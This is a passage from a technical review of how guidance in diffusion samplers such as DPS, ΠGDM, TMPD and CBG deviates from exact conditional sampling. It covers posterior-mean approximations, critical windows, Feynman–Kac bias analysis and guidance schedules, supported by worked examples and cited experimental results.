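DPS guidance = λ · V · a(1 − tanh(ax))

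Exact guidance is a(1 − tanh(ax)), so DPS guidance is λV times the exact value. The table shows both at x = −√ᾱ, the centre of the noisy samples that come from the wrong value, −1.

| Signal fraction ᾱ | Posterior variance V | Exact guidance | DPS guidance | DPS guidance at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10λ | 10.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 2.49 | 1.05λ | 105 |
| 0.9 | 0.00000006 | 19.0 | 0.0000012λ | 0.00012 |

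At ᾱ = 0.01 and λ = 100, the DPS push is a hundred times too strong. The unguided score at that noise level typically has a size of about 1, so the guidance dominates the step when it should only slightly correct it. The cause can be seen at x = 0, where exact guidance for the soft penalty is a · tanh(λ) and DPS gives aλ. The two nearly agree when the penalty is weak. As λ grows, the DPS push grows in proportion, but the exact push levels off because a larger penalty makes no difference once −1 is practically forbidden.

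At ᾱ = 0.9 the opposite failure occurs. A sample at −√ᾱ almost certainly came from −1, so moving it slightly barely changes the posterior mean. The loss at the mean is large but flat, so the push nearly vanishes where exact guidance is strongest in the table. No fixed λ corrects the guidance at both low and high ᾱ, because matching exact guidance takes λ = 1/V, which is 1.0 at ᾱ = 0.01, 2.4 at 0.5 and about 16 million at 0.9.

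DPS must therefore do most of its steering between different kinds of output before a sample's kind is settled, when the posterior mean describes the finished sample worst. Plain DPS switched on only above ᾱ = 0.9, with a λ of ordinary size, would leave nearly half of the samples at −1. Late guidance is better suited to small adjustments within one kind of output, where the possible clean samples still vary a little.

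### The exact gap for linear measurements

With Gaussian data and a linear measurement, the error has a closed form in any number of dimensions. Thaker, Goyal and Vidal (2024), in *Frequency-Guided Posterior Sampling for Diffusion-Based Image Restoration*, derive it for data with mean zero and any covariance. Write A for the matrix of the linear measurement, Aᵀ for its transpose, I for the identity matrix and Cov for the posterior covariance. Then

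exact guidance = √ᾱ_t/(1 − ᾱ_t) · Cov · Aᵀ · (A · Cov · Aᵀ + σ_y² I)⁻¹ · (y − A · m)

DPS guidance = √ᾱ_t/(1 − ᾱ_t) · Cov · Aᵀ · (σ_y² I)⁻¹ · (y − A · m)

Both formulas start from the mismatch between the measurement and the value predicted from the posterior mean. Exact guidance divides this mismatch by the full uncertainty of the prediction, which includes the spread of possible clean samples. DPS divides it by the measurement noise alone, as if the posterior mean were certain to be the finished sample.

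For a direct measurement of one coordinate with posterior variance V, DPS guidance is too strong by a factor of 1 + V/σ_y². With data variance 1 and σ_y = 0.1, the factor is 100 at ᾱ = 0.01, 51 at 0.5, 11 at 0.9 and 2 at 0.99. As σ_y goes to zero, DPS guidance grows without bound, while exact guidance approaches a finite limit. Chung and colleagues avoid this growth in practice by replacing 1/σ_y² with a step size that they tune for each problem.

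The error in this example is therefore worst early, relative to the exact push. The absolute error can behave differently because the factor √ᾱ_t/(1 − ᾱ_t) shrinks both pushes at high noise. Thaker and colleagues calculated the absolute error for one-dimensional signals whose power falls off with frequency, as it does in natural images. They compared a low-pass measurement, which blurs the signal, with a high-pass one, which subtracts the blurred signal to leave only fine detail. The absolute error was small near both ends of the noise schedule for the low-pass measurement, but grew markedly toward high noise for the high-pass one. They suggest that it grew because the high-pass filter amplifies noise in the high frequencies of x_t.

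Their image experiments showed the same contrast. DPS and two of its variants could undo a Gaussian blur but failed to produce coherent images from high-pass measurements. Both problems are linear, so these methods can fail even when the measurement is simple.

To address this, Thaker and colleagues withhold the part of the measurement that a noisy sample cannot yet match. They pass y through a low-pass filter that admits only coarse structure at first and higher frequencies as the noise falls, on a schedule adapted to the data. This improved results on motion deblurring and haze removal. The method uses the fact, described earlier, that large-scale structure survives more noise than detail. It has no equivalent for constraints without a coarse version, such as a chemical filter on molecules.

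### Gaussian approximations

Song, Vahdat and colleagues (2023) proposed another repair, ΠGDM, in *Pseudoinverse-Guided Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems*. It restores the missing uncertainty by treating the possible clean samples as Gaussian around the posterior mean, with the same variance r_t² in every direction. For linear measurements, this replaces the covariance inside the inverse with r_t² I. A common choice is r_t² = 1 − ᾱ_t, which is correct if the data follow a standard normal distribution.

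Boys, Girolami and colleagues use the true posterior covariance in their method, Tweedie moment projected diffusions (TMPD). The Gaussian with the true mean and covariance is closer to the real distribution of clean samples than any other Gaussian, as measured by KL divergence. TMPD is exact for Gaussian data.

Both methods fix the early overshoot in the two-value example. If we treat the penalty as a measurement y = 1 with σ_y² = 1/λ, and again take x = −√ᾱ and λ = 100, ΠGDM gives a push of 0.10 at ᾱ = 0.01 and 2.05 at ᾱ = 0.5. TMPD gives 0.10 and 2.43, and the exact values are 0.10 and 2.49. But at ᾱ = 0.9, ΠGDM gives only 0.00001 and TMPD only 0.00012, while the exact push is 19.0. The true distribution there has two points, −1 and a very unlikely +1. TMPD replaces it with a narrow Gaussian at −1, which puts +1 about 8,000 standard deviations away. Under that Gaussian, y = 1 is far more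 likely to come from a large measurement error than from a clean value of +1, so guidance nearly disappears.

A single Gaussian can also overestimate the likelihood. Geyfman and colleagues consider data from two equally common Gaussian groups with variance 1, centred at −μ and +μ, and a measurement that favours x_0 near zero. Given x_t = 0, the clean samples cluster on either side of zero, but the Gaussian approximation peaks between the clusters. With μ = 4, a measurement variance of 0.1 and ᾱ = 0.5, the ΠGDM variance makes the likelihood about 28 times too high. TMPD widens the Gaussian enough to cover both clusters, but its likelihood is still about 10 times too high.

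Burns and Fridovich-Keil tested ΠGDM and TMPD on small problems where they knew the exact score, which ruled out network error. In three of these problems, the data had several clusters, but a linear measurement left only one plausible. Both methods still produced samples from clusters that did not fit the measurement. Their explanation is that the Gaussians overstate the spread of the clean samples at intermediate noise. Some samples then drift to regions where the unguided score dominates and moves them to the nearest cluster, even if that cluster does not fit the measurement.

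These formulas apply only to linear measurements with Gaussian noise, except for an extension of ΠGDM to noiseless nonlinear measurements that have a kind of inverse. TMPD also requires a lot of computation, because the sampler must build and invert a new matrix at each step. Boys and colleagues reduce the computation by using iterative solvers or by keeping only the diagonal of the covariance, which treats the pixels as independent.

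### Averaging over several clean samples

Loss-guided diffusion (LGD) extends the Gaussian idea to losses with no closed-form average. It draws K samples x^(1), …, x^(K) from a Gaussian around the posterior mean, computes the weight of each and follows

∇ log [(1/K) · Σ exp(−L(x^(i)))]

All K samples share one posterior mean, so the extra computation is mostly K evaluations of the loss. As K grows, the random error disappears and the estimate converges to the value for the Gaussian. With a quadratic penalty and the same variance, that value is the same as ΠGDM's. If the Gaussian has the wrong shape, drawing more samples does not correct it. This form of LGD also fails for a yes/no constraint, because every term in the sum is still flat almost everywhere.

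Geyfman and colleagues instead draw the K clean samples from the true distribution given x_t, for instance by running the rest of the denoising process K times. They call the method Calibrated Bayesian Guidance (CBG). Its simpler version needs no gradient of the loss. It gives each sample a weight w_i = w(x^(i)) and estimates the complete conditional score as

∇ log p_t(x_t | C) ≈ Σ w_i · (√ᾱ_t · x^(i) − x_t)/(1 − ᾱ_t) / Σ w_i

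For a hard constraint, the weights are 0 or 1, so only the acceptable samples contribute to the sum. The formula then points toward their average, as exact guidance does, and it converges to the right value with enough samples.

The number of samples needed depends on h. If 1.7% of the possible clean samples satisfy the constraint, there is an 11% chance that none of 128 does, in which case every weight is zero and the estimate is undefined. For the wrong-side sample at ᾱ = 0.9 in the two-value example, h is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, so sampling would almost never find a clean sample that satisfies the constraint. Early in the run h is close to the base rate, so CBG works best at the noise levels where DPS is least accurate, unless the base rate is itself low. Geyfman and colleagues acknowledge that CBG cannot handle constraints of probability zero, such as exact equalities between continuous quantities.

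They compared the methods on five standard inference problems with known answers. The score was the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell each method's output from correct samples, so 0.5 is ideal and 1 is worst. On average, the gradient-free version of CBG scored 0.527, LGD 0.750 and DPS 0.803. A second version of CBG, which differentiates through the sampler, scored 0.681. Its gradients can be very large when the weight function is sharp, and averaging them out takes many samples. In a separate test on one of the problems, random error shrank for all methods as K increased, but bias disappeared only for the two versions of CBG.

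These problems had formulas for the posterior mean and for drawing clean samples, so the comparison isolates the effect of the approximations but leaves out network error and most of the computation. With a real network, K full denoising runs at each of N steps take KN(N − 1)/2 evaluations, or about 2.5 million for K = 512 and N = 100. Geyfman and colleagues reduce this number by training a one-step generator. They apply it to x_t, add fresh noise to the result and apply it again, which yields varied samples but is not guaranteed to draw from the right distribution.

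On 100 problems of reconstructing black-hole images from radio-telescope data, the shortcut and full denoising runs both reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 26.10 decibels at K = 512 (higher is better), but the shortcut reduced the time per image from about 23 hours to 2.9 minutes. DPS scored 25.86 in 24 seconds. At K = 128, CBG took 48 seconds and scored 25.36, slightly below DPS. Its best score, 27.08, took about six hours. LGD scored 21.22, so averaging over the wrong distribution can be worse than not averaging. However, this ratio measures closeness to one true image, and a method can score well without sampling the right distribution.

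### Sampler or maximiser

DPS often produces good images despite its errors. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* that it succeeds because it behaves more like a search for the most probable image given the measurement (maximum a posteriori estimation) than like sampling. Such a search returns nearly the same image on every run, instead of the different plausible images a sampler should produce.

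Their evidence comes from enlarging photographs eightfold to 512 by 512 pixels. They used StableSR, a diffusion model trained specifically for this task, as a reference for the correct conditional score. A second trained model, with a different network, came much closer to StableSR's score than the unguided model did, which supports using StableSR as a reference. The DPS score was further from the reference than the unguided score was at every setting except a step size of 0.05 at t ≥ 500, where DPS was marginally closer but produced poor images.

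Larger step sizes increased the score error but improved the images. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, was 131.0 at a step size of 0.05 and 58.5 at 4.8, the best of the four sizes tested. StableSR reached 29.1. Exact guidance is weak at high noise, so an unguided score can be very close to the correct one there even though it does not use the measurement. The accuracy of the score at a given step is therefore a poor guide to whether the finished image will fit the measurement.

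A second test uses the fact that a true score averages to zero over its own distribution. Xu and colleagues averaged the scores of 1,000 samples at the first denoising step. The average had a magnitude of about 0.40 for the unguided model, 0.39 for StableSR and 5.86 for DPS at the best step size. DPS was therefore adding a large, systematic push before the sample contained any useful information.

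Finally, they drew 50 images from one measurement with each method. The average standard deviation per pixel was 0.045 for DPS and 0.394 for StableSR. The paper lists 0.3939 for both StableSR's average score and its pixel variation, so one of the two may be a copying error. The example images also vary less under DPS, which is consistent with its lower reported deviation.

Xu and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues' lower bound as a further reason to doubt that DPS estimates the conditional score. Xu and colleagues' own measurements are stronger evidence, because the bound concerns the value of the loss and not its gradient. They also changed the algorithm to maximise explicitly, taking several gradient steps at each noise level, and report better images, as one would expect if DPS works by maximisation.

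Still, the experiments do not show that DPS maximises any particular probability. An oversized push toward the measurement could by itself produce a large score error, a nonzero average and low variety. According to the Gaussian calculation, such a push occurs whenever the measurement is precise and the possible clean samples vary widely. Both conditions hold in the early steps of eightfold enlargement.

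## How early errors reach the finished sample

Later steps may remove, preserve or enlarge the error from an oversized early push, depending on the noise level and on how many separate clusters the data form. If the error survives, either some samples violate the constraint, or the samples meet it but appear in the wrong proportions, which a satisfaction rate can't detect.

### Critical windows

Raya and Ambrogioni describe denoising as motion through a landscape that changes as the noise falls. In the two-value example, the average movement in one small step is β_t times

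x/2 + (√ᾱ · tanh(ax) − x) / (1 − ᾱ)

The first term undoes the shrinkage from noising, and the second is the score. At high noise the movement always points toward x = 0, so the landscape has a single valley there. The slope of the movement at x = 0 is 1/2 + (2ᾱ − 1)/(1 − ᾱ)². It turns positive when ᾱ rises above √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414, at about t = 290 on Ho and colleagues' schedule. From then on x = 0 is a ridge between two valleys, whose bottoms move toward +1 and −1 as the noise vanishes. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, because the landscape stays symmetric while each sample ends up on one side.

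The effect of a disturbance depends on when it happens. Well before the split, the sample drifts back toward the centre, so a displacement at the first denoising step shrinks to about 2% of its original size by t = 500. Near the split, the landscape amplifies small displacements. Well after it, the sample returns to the bottom of whichever valley it is in.

The table quantifies this for the two-value example. The middle column is the average slope of h, which is the change in the chance of finishing at +1 per unit shift in the noisy sample, if the rest of the run is exact and unguided. The last column is the steady push needed to overcome the strongest pull back toward −1, ignoring random noise.

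| Signal fraction ᾱ | Change in the chance of +1 per unit moved | Push needed to leave the −1 valley |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | none (single valley) |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 7.2 |
| 0.99 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 96 |

A late push therefore has to be very strong to change the outcome. At ᾱ = 0.9, exact guidance (19.0) is strong enough, but the DPS push has almost vanished, so a sample that enters the wrong valley under DPS will almost certainly stay there.

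*The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (2023) relates the split to phase transitions in magnets. Susceptibility measures how far a small force shifts the resting position, and it becomes infinite exactly at the critical point. The paper conjectures that output diversity depends on sampling the region around this point properly. In an actual run, the noise level keeps changing, so the response stays finite, as the middle column shows.

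### Random errors and steady ones

If early disturbances fade, a sampler should be able to skip the early steps. Raya and Ambrogioni tested this on image models trained with 1,000 noise levels. They started generation at progressively lower noise levels, each time from a standard normal sample, although that is no longer the correct starting distribution. On all their data sets, image quality stayed roughly constant or improved at first, then fell sharply when generation started too late. Starting late from a better-matched Gaussian improved a five-step deterministic sampler's Fréchet inception distance on CIFAR-10 from 44.61 to 26.36 (lower is better). Part of this gain may come from using the five steps at the noise levels where they matter most.

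These experiments concern unguided runs, where early errors are mostly random, but guidance errors can point the same way at every step. At high noise the pull toward the centre is about x/2, so a steady extra push G moves the resting position by 2G, however quickly each displacement would fade on its own. In the two-value example, if the noise stayed at ᾱ = 0.01, the DPS push with λ = 100 would hold the sample near x = 6, six standard deviations from the centre, where a score network would have had almost no training data. The sample then enters the critical window with a strong bias toward one side.

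In that example the bias is harmless because +1 is the only acceptable value and DPS pushes toward it. If several kinds of output are acceptable, the same bias can change their proportions. It can also cause constraint violations if the average clean sample gives a misleading direction for guidance.

### Different choices at different noise levels

A sampler settles the distinctions in real data at different times, because the critical signal fraction depends on how far apart the alternatives are. For clean values of +r and −r, this fraction is √(1 + r⁴) − r² by Raya and Ambrogioni's formula for normalised data. It is 0.414 for r = 1 but only about 0.005 for r = 10, so the sampler chooses between distant alternatives much earlier.

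Handke and colleagues (2025) measured the timing through the conditional entropy of the class, the uncertainty about the class that remains after seeing the noisy sample. They estimated it by running a class-conditional and an unconditional prediction side by side. At each denoising step, they compared how well the two predictions matched the step the sampler took and used the comparison to update the probability of the class. The sample gains the most information about its class where the entropy falls fastest.

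The first test used four clean values, −8, −4, 6 and 8, for which the exact entropy is easy to approximate. The entropy changed fastest at the points where the corresponding branches of the process separate. When deer were compared with several other classes in CIFAR-10, deer and cars, which look very different, separated earlier in generation than more similar pairs. A biased push in the first half of a run may therefore determine whether an image shows an animal or a vehicle without determining the species.

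Handke and colleagues (2026) explain why each window is narrow. Information about the choice between two classes changes at a rate proportional to the average of the rival class's probability given the noisy sample multiplied by the squared difference between the two classes' scores. The rival's probability is exponentially small at low noise and the two scores are nearly the same at high noise, so the product is large only in between, where λ, the squared distance between the noisy class centres divided by their variance, is around 1.

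Because λ grows with the number of coordinates d, the window for two Gaussian classes sits near a signal fraction of order 1/d. Its length in continuous noising time stays roughly constant, while the time needed to reach it grows like half the logarithm of d, so the transition becomes relatively sharper in higher dimensions. This sharpening does not occur in models that add noise without shrinking the sample, when time is measured by the noise's standard deviation. Handke and colleagues leave open how much this difference matters in practice. It seems to come from how time is measured, since the range of λ is the same in both cases.

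### The distribution that DPS produces

Critical windows explain why an error can last, but not how large it is in the finished distribution. *Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling* (Porteous, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for that size, assuming a perfect score and infinitely small steps. The paper uses a continuous time s with ᾱ = exp(−2s), so s = 0 is clean data.

Their derivation starts from a sequence of densities that they call the surrogate path:

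μ_s(x) = p_s(x) · exp(−L(m_s(x))) / Z_s

Here m_s(x) is the posterior mean, L is the loss and Z_s makes the total probability 1. At s = 0 the posterior mean is x itself, so μ_0 is exactly the correct posterior. At very high noise the posterior mean hardly depends on x, and μ_s approaches a standard normal distribution. Both limits are correct despite the Jensen gap at intermediate noise levels. The score of μ_s is exactly the one DPS uses, which is the unguided score plus the DPS push.

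DPS nevertheless fails to follow this path. Turning one density on the path into the next requires samples to drift along the score, noise to spread them out, and probability to be removed in some places and added in others. Porteous and colleagues call this last change the reaction term. DPS omits it because it only moves samples and cannot create or delete them. The exact h-function is the only weight that equals exp(−L) at the clean end and has no reaction term, so exact guidance needs no such correction.

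For DPS, the rate at which probability should disappear at x is

c(s, x) = ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ)² · tr(Σ · H · Σ) − ‖g‖² − d(log Z_s)/ds

where Σ is the posterior covariance, H is the matrix of second derivatives of L at the posterior mean and g is the DPS push. Write q for the density of finished DPS samples. The Feynman–Kac formula, a standard link between such density equations and averages over random paths, then gives

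q(x) / μ_0(x) ≈ E[exp(∫ c(s, X_s) ds) | X_0 = x]

The average is over noising paths X_s that start at the finished sample x. The formula is approximate only because it omits the full theorem's factor for the small mismatch at the starting noise.

Applying the formula to a possible output means adding noise to it many times, accumulating c along each path and averaging the results. DPS produces too many of the outputs whose average is above 1. For a quadratic loss, c is high where the posterior mean already fits the measurement and low where DPS would have to apply strong guidance. DPS therefore favours outputs that need little guidance during sampling.

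For smooth losses this ratio is positive and finite, so idealised DPS can still produce every output that the correct posterior allows, but in the wrong proportions. It may produce too many outputs that fit the measurement badly. The formula does not cover errors from a learned score or from using a finite number of steps.

### When later steps erase the error

With a single Gaussian cluster, the effect on the output is mild. Suppose the data are standard normal and the measurement is y = x_0 plus noise with precision α = 1/σ_y². The DPS equation is then linear, and solving it gives a Gaussian output:

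| | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct posterior | y · α/(1 + α) | 1/(1 + α) |
| DPS | y · (1 − exp(−α)) | (1 − exp(−2α))/(2α) |

For σ_y = 0.1, DPS samples lie slightly too close to the measurement, and their variance is 0.0050 instead of the correct 0.0099. The DPS push at ᾱ = 0.01 was a hundred times too strong in this same problem, but later guidance erases that error. A displacement at ᾱ = 0.5 shrinks by a factor of more than 10²¹ before the end, and about 98% of the final variance comes from signal fractions above 0.98.

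Porteous and colleagues find the same tendency for linear measurements in general. They argue that low noise levels contribute most to the integral of c, because the posterior mean responds less and less to x once s exceeds about 1 (ᾱ below about 0.14). Replacing the noisy path with its starting point x then gives a simple approximation, in which DPS treats the measurement as less noisy than it is, with precision α + 2α²K instead of α. Here K accumulates the squared response of the predicted measurement to changes in x.

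This approximation predicts the direction of the bias better than its size. For standard normal data, K is 1/2, so at α = 0.4 the approximation gives an effective precision of 0.56, whereas the exact DPS variance corresponds to 0.45.

### From 50/50 to 99/1

The bias is severe in the second experiment, where Porteous and colleagues used a two-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians centred at heights +5.5 and −5.5. They measured the height, with an observed value of 0 and a noise variance of 2.5. The upper cluster has a variance of 1.5 in height, against 0.3 for the lower one, so conditioning on the measurement moves the upper cluster's samples closer to zero. In the correct posterior, the clusters are centred at heights of about 3.4 and −4.9.

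They gave the lower cluster 80.9% of the unguided probability so that the correct posterior would split evenly. They then ran DPS for 1,000 steps with the exact score and the exact posterior mean.

| | Upper cluster | Lower cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided data | 19.1% | 80.9% |
| Correct posterior, 100,000 samples | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| DPS, 100,000 samples | 99.07% | 0.93% |
| Feynman–Kac prediction for DPS | 99.05% | 0.95% |

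The formula and the simulation agree closely, although a total that should equal 1 came out as 1.087 in the numerical solution. No network was involved, so network error cannot explain the result.

DPS would score higher than the correct sampler on the usual measure of constraint satisfaction. A verifier that accepts heights between −4 and 4 would accept about 38% of samples from the correct posterior. Changing only the cluster shares to those of DPS would raise this to about 71%, and DPS also shifts the samples within each cluster toward zero. The bias raises the acceptance rate but nearly eliminates a kind of output that should make up half the total.

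Porteous and colleagues use their low-noise approximation to explain both effects. A sampler that overestimates the precision of the measurement draws each cluster toward zero and penalises the more distant cluster too heavily. The timing is consistent with this explanation for the shift within clusters, since guidance late in the run can still make such adjustments.

The share of samples in each cluster must settle earlier. By ᾱ = 0.5, the centres of the noisy clusters are almost eight units apart, while each cluster has a standard deviation of about one. In the roughly 250 remaining steps, DPS guidance could move a typical sample in the lower cluster by only about half a unit. Guidance had to redirect about 80% of all samples to the upper cluster, and it could do this only while they could still end up in either cluster.

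The early push was also much too strong. At very high noise, the average height of the possible clean samples is −3.4, and the average in the correct posterior is −0.7, so exact guidance should shift the average by 2.7. The DPS formula, with a posterior variance of about 19, gives a displacement of 26, nearly ten times as large. The ratio alone does not determine the final shares, because the push changes direction once the posterior mean crosses zero, but the error was already large before the clusters separated.

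Weighting the finished samples by μ_0/q would restore the correct distribution in theory. But in this experiment, the few samples in the lower cluster would need half the total weight, and the 100,000 DPS samples would be equivalent to at most about 3,700 independent ones.

A remedy that needs less computation is to reduce the variation in c during the run. Porteous and colleagues show that STSL, an existing variant of DPS, does this by adding a push toward noisy samples with a small posterior covariance. If that push is too strong, it introduces its own bias. An ideal extra push would in principle remove the bias completely, but they note that computing it directly is exponentially slow.

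### A reference built from finite samples

The Feynman–Kac formula explains the bias of DPS but not of the Gaussian methods, and evaluating it is difficult for complicated data. Burns and Fridovich-Keil compare all of these methods with a reference that they can calculate at every noise level. They replace the data distribution by N samples x^(1), …, x^(N). For a measurement y = A(x_0) with Gaussian noise, the correct distribution of noisy samples is then

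p_t(x | y) = Σ W_i · N(x; √ᾱ · x^(i), (1 − ᾱ)I)

where W_i is the likelihood of y given x^(i), divided by the sum of these likelihoods over all N samples. To draw from it, one picks a data point with probability W_i and adds the right amount of noise, without running a denoising process. The formula works for nonlinear measurements as well as linear ones, because it only ever applies A to clean samples.

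The reference's error shrinks like 1/√N at a fixed noise level. The reference is least reliable near the end of the run, where it collapses onto individual data points even though the true distribution may be smooth. Burns and Fridovich-Keil therefore use it for intermediate noise levels. Their main comparison used N = 4,096, and the reference's error was well below that of the tested samplers over most of the run.

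All test problems were one-dimensional, with 400 time points and exact unguided scores. The table shows four cases for DPS with its theoretical strength, 1/σ_y². The shares in the second row follow from the formula for W_i.

| Clean data | Measurement | Correct posterior | DPS output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4, −1.2, −0.8, 2.5, 5.5 | x² ≈ 6.25 | 2.5 only | mostly other values, 2.5 rarely |
| −2.7, −0.7, 0.3, 1.3, 3.3 | x² ≈ 1.09 | 49% −0.7, 2% 0.3, 49% 1.3 | only one of the two common values |
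| two Gaussian clusters | x ≈ 0.3 | one cluster | one cluster, too narrow |
| −4, −1.2, −0.8, 2.5, 5.5 | x ≈ −4 | −4 only | −4 only |

In the first row, DPS violates the constraint, probably because the average clean sample is negative. The five values, weighted by their probabilities, average −0.5. DPS pushes this average toward −2.5, away from the correct answer, to bring its square closer to 6.25. No clean sample equals −2.5, but a mixture of −4 and −1.2 can have that average. When the noise falls and the sample has to become a single value, it is on the wrong side of zero.

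In the second row, the same mechanism gives a different result. The average is +0.3, so DPS pushes toward positive values. The value 1.3 fits the measurement as well as −0.7 does, so the samples meet the constraint as closely as the data allow, but half of the correct distribution is missing. Whether a wrong early push violates the constraint or distorts the mix of samples can depend on what lies in its direction.

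In the third row, DPS samples the right region but with the wrong spread, as it did for the single Gaussian. In the last row, the mean and the spread were both wrong halfway through the run, but every finished sample was correct.

Burns and Fridovich-Keil also tried the common version of DPS with a tuned step size, testing settings from 0.01 to 0.49. In the first case, every setting produced values that contradicted the measurement, and settings above 0.13 never produced 2.5. In the second case, tuning gave a worse result than the theoretical strength did. Tuning helped in other problems, so these failures do not rule out a better schedule.

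The Gaussian methods, ΠGDM and TMPD, fail for nearly the opposite reason. They overestimate the spread, which lets some samples drift into clusters that do not fit the measurement. Burns and Fridovich-Keil describe this as committing too early to clusters in the data. The resulting samples can violate the constraint outright, and because of the landscape, later guidance seldom corrects them.

These failures can occur even with a linear measurement and only one plausible answer if the unguided data has several clusters, because an error in spread can then send a sample to the wrong cluster. With a single Gaussian cluster and a linear measurement, even DPS errs only moderately. A single cluster doesn't rule out failure when the measurement is nonlinear, however. For Gaussian data and the measurement x³ − 3x, the correct posterior has three peaks, and DPS missed the smallest.

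The study uses one-dimensional problems, which cannot show how often such errors occur in images, and it presents most of its results as density plots instead of failure rates. The errors could still have serious consequences in medical imaging. Burns and Fridovich-Keil give the example of a sampler that reconstructs a healthy-looking image from a magnetic resonance scan of a tumour. The image would contradict the measurements, but a doctor could hardly notice, because people cannot read the raw measurements. The researchers expect learned scores to make the problem worse.

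## How large each guidance step should be

Strengthening the guidance early in a run can make more samples satisfy a constraint, but it tends to make them less realistic and more alike. It is the usual response when too many samples violate the constraint, and it is especially tempting early on because exact guidance is so weak there. Near the end of a run, strong guidance is often necessary, but it is difficult to satisfy the constraint without overshooting it.

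### Scales and schedules

Most samplers multiply the guidance term by a number γ, the guidance scale, and follow

∇ log p_t(x) + γ · ∇ log h_t(x)

This is the score of a density proportional to p_t · h_t^γ. On clean data, the h of a hard constraint is 0 or 1, so raising it to the power γ does not change the target distribution. In practice, the scale does change the distribution of the samples because, as Jaiswal and Farooque note, they do not follow these densities from one noise level to the next unless γ is 1. DPS has the same problem with its surrogate path.

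In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) showed the harm in a one-dimensional example with exact scores. The target class had two clusters. Classifier-free guidance with a weight of 6 pushed samples far from where noisy data lie, and one cluster almost disappeared from the output. Lowering the weight to 1 at high noise restored both clusters, while lowering it at low noise changed little.

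They therefore proposed a guidance interval, a range of noise levels outside which the weight stays at 1. For ImageNet photographs at 512 by 512 pixels, the best interval covered 6 of the 32 denoising steps, at signal fractions between about 0.28 and 0.97. It improved the Fréchet inception distance (FID) of the best existing model from 1.81 to 1.40, mostly by making the images more varied. Tests that switched guidance on or off at a single step consistently underestimated the harm, which suggests that the harm builds up over consecutive steps, as expected from a steady push in one direction.

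A weight of 1 still uses the class label, so outside the interval the sampler follows the network's estimate of the exact conditional score. The experiment provides evidence against exaggerated early guidance, but little about early guidance at its correct strength. It measured image quality and variety but did not test whether the images satisfied a constraint.

Schedules learned by optimisation follow a similar pattern. Those in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) had weak guidance at high noise and stronger guidance at some intermediate levels. Extra guidance at high noise alone changed the layout of the image most. At intermediate levels it moved the image toward the prompt with less disruption, and at low noise it mainly changed details.

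*Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) reports that guidance at the usual scales, which are above 1, makes predictions of the posterior mean less accurate but improves the samples. The paper's explanation is that the predictions vary less than real data do, and guidance restores the missing variance. A rule that matches the two variances reproduced the hand-picked scales of eleven models for images, video, audio and other data. If this explanation is right, the usual scales compensate for the predictions' low variance, and there is no particular reason for them to suit a hard constraint.

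A constant guidance scale can work better than a schedule. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Correcting Guided Diffusion Trajectories with Spectral Alignment*, compared constant classifier-free guidance with a time-varying version on three text-to-image models at their default scales. The constant version scored higher on most measures of human preference. They also found that moderate guidance brought the balance of coarse and fine detail in partly denoised images closer to that of real images at the same noise level, while excessive guidance moved it further away.

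The schedule matters more when guidance differentiates a loss at the posterior mean and the run has few steps. In *Learned End-to-End Guidance Schedules for Diffusion Models*, Barthakur, Niepert and Chamon (2026) trained one scale per denoising step on a small set of examples. They enlarged photographs fourfold in 50 steps and measured the perceptual distance to the true image (lower is better). The distance was 0.409 with a constant scale, 0.224 with a schedule labelled as a linear increase, 0.521 with one labelled as a linear decrease, and 0.222 with the learned schedule. With 100 steps, the distance for the constant scale fell to 0.235.

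Stronger guidance could not replace a good schedule of scales. When Barthakur and colleagues filled in missing parts of faces in only 10 steps, a constant scale of 0.15 produced a plausible but incorrect face. Raising it to 2.0 produced unrealistic, oversaturated images that matched the known pixels no better. They also found that the earlier a step is, the less its scale affects the loss of the finished sample. The final loss alone therefore provided little information about the early scales, so they trained on the loss at every step.

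### Steps of fixed size

Normalized guidance goes further than a schedule by dividing each sample's guidance gradient by its length, which leaves only the direction and lets the designer choose the step size. This keeps guidance strong early in the run, when exact guidance would be weak. Several training-free methods normalize guidance this way, including the spherical constraint of Yang and colleagues.

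Jaiswal and Farooque measured the difference on CIFAR-10 with classifiers trained on noised images. The table gives the average size of the guidance term at a scale of 1, in the units of the network's noise prediction.

| Step t | Standard, red pixels | Standard, bright top half | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0.091 | 0.141 | 1.000 |
| 699 | 0.245 | 0.526 | 0.997 |
| 499 | 0.401 | 0.099 | 0.960 |
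| 299 | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.777 |
| 99 | 0.069 | 0.006 | 0.321 |

Standard guidance is strongest in the middle of the run. It peaks earlier for brightness, whose signal survives more noise. Normalized guidance is strongest at the first step, where it is 11 times the standard size for red pixels and 7 times for brightness. It is also far too strong late in the run, when most samples already meet the constraint and need little guidance.

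At a scale of 5, normalized guidance reached 100% satisfaction on all four of Jaiswal and Farooque's image constraints. But its FID, measured against real images that satisfy the constraint, was worse, at 1.6 to 3.2 times that of their unnormalized method at the same scale. For red pixels, FID was 187.0 with normalization and 58.2 without. The normalized samples had collapsed into a few types of image, such as a red field with a small object. The unnormalized method already satisfied the constraints 95.9% to 100% of the time, so the stronger guidance raised satisfaction by at most about four percentage points.

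Comparing the rules at the same scale exaggerates the gap, because the normalized step is larger. At a scale of 1, normalized guidance satisfied the red-pixel constraint 95.1% of the time with an FID of 61.7. The unnormalized method at a scale of 2 did better on both, with 97.7% and an FID of 50.6, but the difference is much smaller than at equal scales.

Guidance that is too strong can even lower the satisfaction rate. Jaiswal and Farooque tried to get nearly grey images from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5, which produced them 7.2% of the time without guidance. Normalized guidance reached 65.1% at a scale of 10 but fell to 24.7% at a scale of 75. Their unnormalized method improved over the whole range they tested, reaching 60.0% at a scale of 75. Normalized guidance had the higher peak, but a user would have to find the right scale to reach it.

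### Why each sample needs its own step

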